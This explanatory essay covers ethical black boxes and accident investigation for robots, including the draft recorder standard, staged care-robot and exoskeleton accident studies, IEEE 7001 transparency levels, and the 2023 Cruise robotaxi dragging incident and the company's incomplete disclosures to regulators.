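Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They call it "ethical" because they think using a robot among people without one would be irresponsible. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. By then the team had built versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

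The box can store sensor readings, camera images, sound, commands from people, the movements the software ordered and those the robot made. It can also store each decision with a reason. When it is full, new records replace the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. As Winfield and colleagues point out, a robot that consulted its box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule. A company could avoid the problem by keeping a second copy of the records for explanations.

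Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 values, including the pilots' use of the controls and the autopilot's settings. The main difference is that an ethical black box should also record why the machine chose an action, because there may be no pilot to ask. Charisi and colleagues want it to include the internal states of any software that applies ethical rules. The box would also hold pictures and voices of people near the robot.

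The draft requires much less than this. The operating records must include little beyond the time and a checksum, a number that helps reveal damaged data. All sensor readings, the decision and the reason for it are optional. In the draft's example, the reason is "obstacle detected", which wouldn't explain to the man in the driveway why the robot had ignored him.

The draft suggests recording movements every 2 seconds and images every 10 seconds or less often. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second would cover 15 metres between pictures, so it could hit someone and move on without photographing the collision. The storage needed for more frequent pictures hardly justifies such long gaps, since one picture a second would take up 1.1 gigabytes an hour at the image size in the draft's example, about 307 kilobytes.

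### What staged accidents revealed

A log is only part of an investigation. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, propose a method modelled on aviation, where accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Under this method, investigators gather statements and data, then draw a graph linking each event to its causes. They test each link by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause.

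An invented case demonstrates the method. An elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on the floor while her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot did not cause her fall, so the investigators treat its failure to call for help as a second accident. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in her home. Its own sensors were also giving errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had wiped them with disinfectant.

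Rose had forgotten to wear her fall bracelet, but it also relied on the hub, so wearing it would have made no difference. The robot had correctly announced several times that it couldn't connect, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators recommend that the robot alert an engineer instead.

Witnesses may not remember what a robot said. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, interviewed 22 people online and asked them to imagine being the neighbour who found Rose. All of them heard that the robot couldn't connect to the internet. When they described the events immediately afterwards, several didn't mention that it had spoken or moved towards them, even when the interviewer prompted them. But they were looking at drawings on a screen, and people might remember a real emergency differently.

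*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that the team staged in February 2024 with volunteers and real equipment in a mock warehouse. In the story, Paul, who lifts boxes in a powered exoskeleton, argues with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor until a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from shielding himself. His manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

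Two investigators who had not seen the performance inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

| Question | Evidence in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exoskeleton fail when the box fell? | Every value dropped to zero | It lost power (high confidence) |
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement, but data from the muscle sensors was missing | Perhaps not (low confidence) |

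The log supported Paul's account of the failure rather than his manager's guess. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but it recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" signal, because zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The conclusion was certainly right in this case, because the organisers had cut the power themselves.

Even working muscle sensors might not have settled the dispute over the push. The log recorded elbow positions once a second, so it could have missed a quick shove or one from the shoulders.

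The investigators had trouble interpreting the muscle data and wanted software that could plot or replay it. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, because it records only part of what happened. One staged accident can't show how well the method works in general, especially as the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had helped write the scenario.

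### Grading a robot under IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades how transparent a system is to each of five groups, from level 0 (not transparent) to level 5 (most transparent). The table follows Winfield and colleagues' account of the draft standard, including its worked examples, so the published wording may differ.

| Group | What a robot or its maker must provide |
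|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual. 2: an interactive version. 3: answers to "Why did you just do that?" 4: answers to "What would you do if ...?" |
| Public and bystanders | 1: a robot that people can recognise as a machine. 2: information about its sensors and the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 2: a description of the system and how the maker validated it. 3: a simulation. Higher levels may require source code |
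| Accident investigators | 1: a recording of the surroundings. 2: a timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements. 3: a standard format, plus decisions. 4: reasons for decisions. 5: tools to visualise the log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management. 2: an ethical risk assessment. 3: ethical governance. 4: complete audit trails |

The draft standard did not define level 5 for users, but IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published standard as having five levels for every group.

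Suppose the delivery company has help pages in its app, test documents and a quality certificate. Its robots announce that they are robots. Their logs contain sensor readings, commands, movements, decisions and the penalties behind those decisions, in a format the company invented.

| Group | Level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | Letting customers ask why the robot has stopped (level 3) |
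| Public and bystanders | 1 | Marking the cameras and explaining what they store (level 2) |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | Providing a simulation (level 3) |
| Accident investigators | 2 | Using a standard log format (level 4) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | Assessing the ethical risks (level 2) |

The robot's log contains the reasons that level 4 requires, but the levels for investigators are cumulative, and the robot fails level 3 because its log isn't in a standard format. A competitor that used a standard format could reach level 4 even if it gave "obstacle detected" as the reason for every stop. The draft requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of an action, but a logged reason doesn't prove that it meets this requirement. Someone would still have to replay the stop without the supposed cause to see whether the robot still stops.

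A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so almost any robot with a manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues recognise that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and want an assessment to list its level for each group.

IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active, and in June 2026 a catalogue entry for it showed no amendments or corrections. Since publishing the standard, IEEE has approved related projects, including the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* in November 2025. But *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) notes that auditing services and frameworks are still limited for robots, although various ones exist for other AI systems. The delivery company might therefore have to assess itself rather than rely on an outside auditor.

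### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. As Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) describes, the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

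"It pulled over because it detected a side collision" would be a true explanation of the second movement, but anyone who heard only this wouldn't learn that the car had dragged someone. People had to find that out from other evidence. Cruise's safety team and contractors took more than 100 photographs and videos that night, and one contractor photographed a trail of blood.

The next day, Cruise met officials from the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Cruise's own summary, more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before these meetings, including some who briefed the officials. Those employees planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions. But ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that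 transmission problems made it hard or impossible for regulators to see the car pull over, and that Cruise's staff didn't mention it. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to documents Bloomberg News reviewed, Cruise had told some regulators in early communications only that the car stopped after hitting her.

The car did stop, but then it moved again. A standard question such as "What did the vehicle do between first contact and its final stop?" would have made it much harder to omit the second movement. Regulators could also have required the video as a file, so that a poor connection didn't limit what they saw.

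The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise lost many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty and NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA.

Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) submitted the firm's report to the Public Utilities Commission. The firm criticised the company but found that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. He also noted that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report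 to NHTSA.

The car dragged the woman because of a software error, but better explanations from the software wouldn't have fixed the company's account, because employees already knew what had happened and failed to tell the officials. According to Fortune (2024), even the later investigators couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen that evening. Delivery robots have human supervisors too, so their companies should record what appears on the supervisors' screens as well as what the robots detect.

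### Secrecy, privacy and blame

A company may not want to release a log because competitors could learn how its software works, or attackers could find its weaknesses. Investigators of self-driving car crashes have had to ask manufacturers for data from proprietary recorders. One compromise is for the company to give the injured person a plain explanation, and for an independent investigator to read the whole log in confidence and check the explanation against it. The company could tell the man with the cane that its software had detected him but wasn't sure enough that he was a person. That would reveal very little about how the software works.

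Privacy is harder to protect. If 50 delivery robots each take one picture a second for ten hours a day, they take 1.8 million pictures daily, nearly all showing people who have nothing to do with any accident. Deleting the pictures after a day would protect those people, but someone who spent two days in hospital after an accident would find the evidence gone. Keeping them for 30 days would mean storing 54 million.

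The company could delete most pictures after a day but save those taken around a collision. This fails if the robot doesn't recognise the collision, and the robots that most need investigating may be the ones that misunderstand what they have hit. A report from a passer-by should also stop the company from deleting the pictures, although this depends on someone reporting the accident within a day.

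Even a complete log may not contain a reason that people can understand. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand its behaviour. For the man in the driveway, engineers could use the log to find where the 0.3 entered the decision, but not why the network rated him so low. They might learn more by testing the network on pictures of other people with canes.

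The injured person and the investigator may also want to use the log differently. In aviation, investigators keep their work separate from efforts to assign blame, and the information they collect in major investigations may not be used to support legal claims. This encourages people to speak openly. But the man with the cane may need the log to get compensation, and IEEE 7001 lists lawyers among the people to whom a robot should be transparent. A fair rule might protect what employees tell safety investigators but give both sides the robot's data.

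He also has to know whom to contact. Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of an air accident investigation branch for robots that work among people, so he might have to rely on the manufacturer. The draft black box standard requires a responsible person's name and contact details, but only in the log. The company should also print them on the robot, and have the robot read them aloud for people who can't see them.
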